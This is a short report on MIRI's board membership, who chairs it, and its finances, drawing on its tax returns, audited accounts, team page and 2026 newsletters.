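MIRI's *Team* page, as of May 2026, lists the same five directors as the returns for 2021 to 2024: Borgeson, Soares, Yudkowsky, Salamon and Evans. The 2024 return is the last direct evidence that Yudkowsky was chair, as the page does not identify one. He probably still holds the post, since the page's board list gives his staff title, "Co-Founder", and describes Evans, Borgeson and Salamon simply as directors.

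MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), reported new "generous donations" but no changes to the board, and MIRI's updates page in November 2026 reported none either. The page did include a statement endorsed on MIRI's behalf by Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky. The same three people received research budgets in 2023, and one of them has no vote on the board. The named endorsers did not include the three unpaid directors, who hold the formal majority.

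MIRI's return for 2025 should show who was chair that year, but the newest one on ProPublica is for 2024. MIRI signed the 2024 return on 7 November 2025, so on the same timetable it would sign the 2025 return in November 2026.

MIRI had net assets of $15.2 million at the end of 2024, about half as much as three years earlier. Its tax return shows a deficit of $5.0 million for the year, almost the same as in 2023. The audited accounts show net assets falling by less, $4.4 million, because they include gains on investments that MIRI had not yet sold. Donors had restricted the use of $6.3 million of the $15.2 million, which left the directors about $9.0 million to spend at their discretion, enough for less than a year and a half at the 2024 rate. MIRI hasn't disclosed the size of the 2026 donations mentioned in its June newsletter, so its reserves could now be considerably larger.
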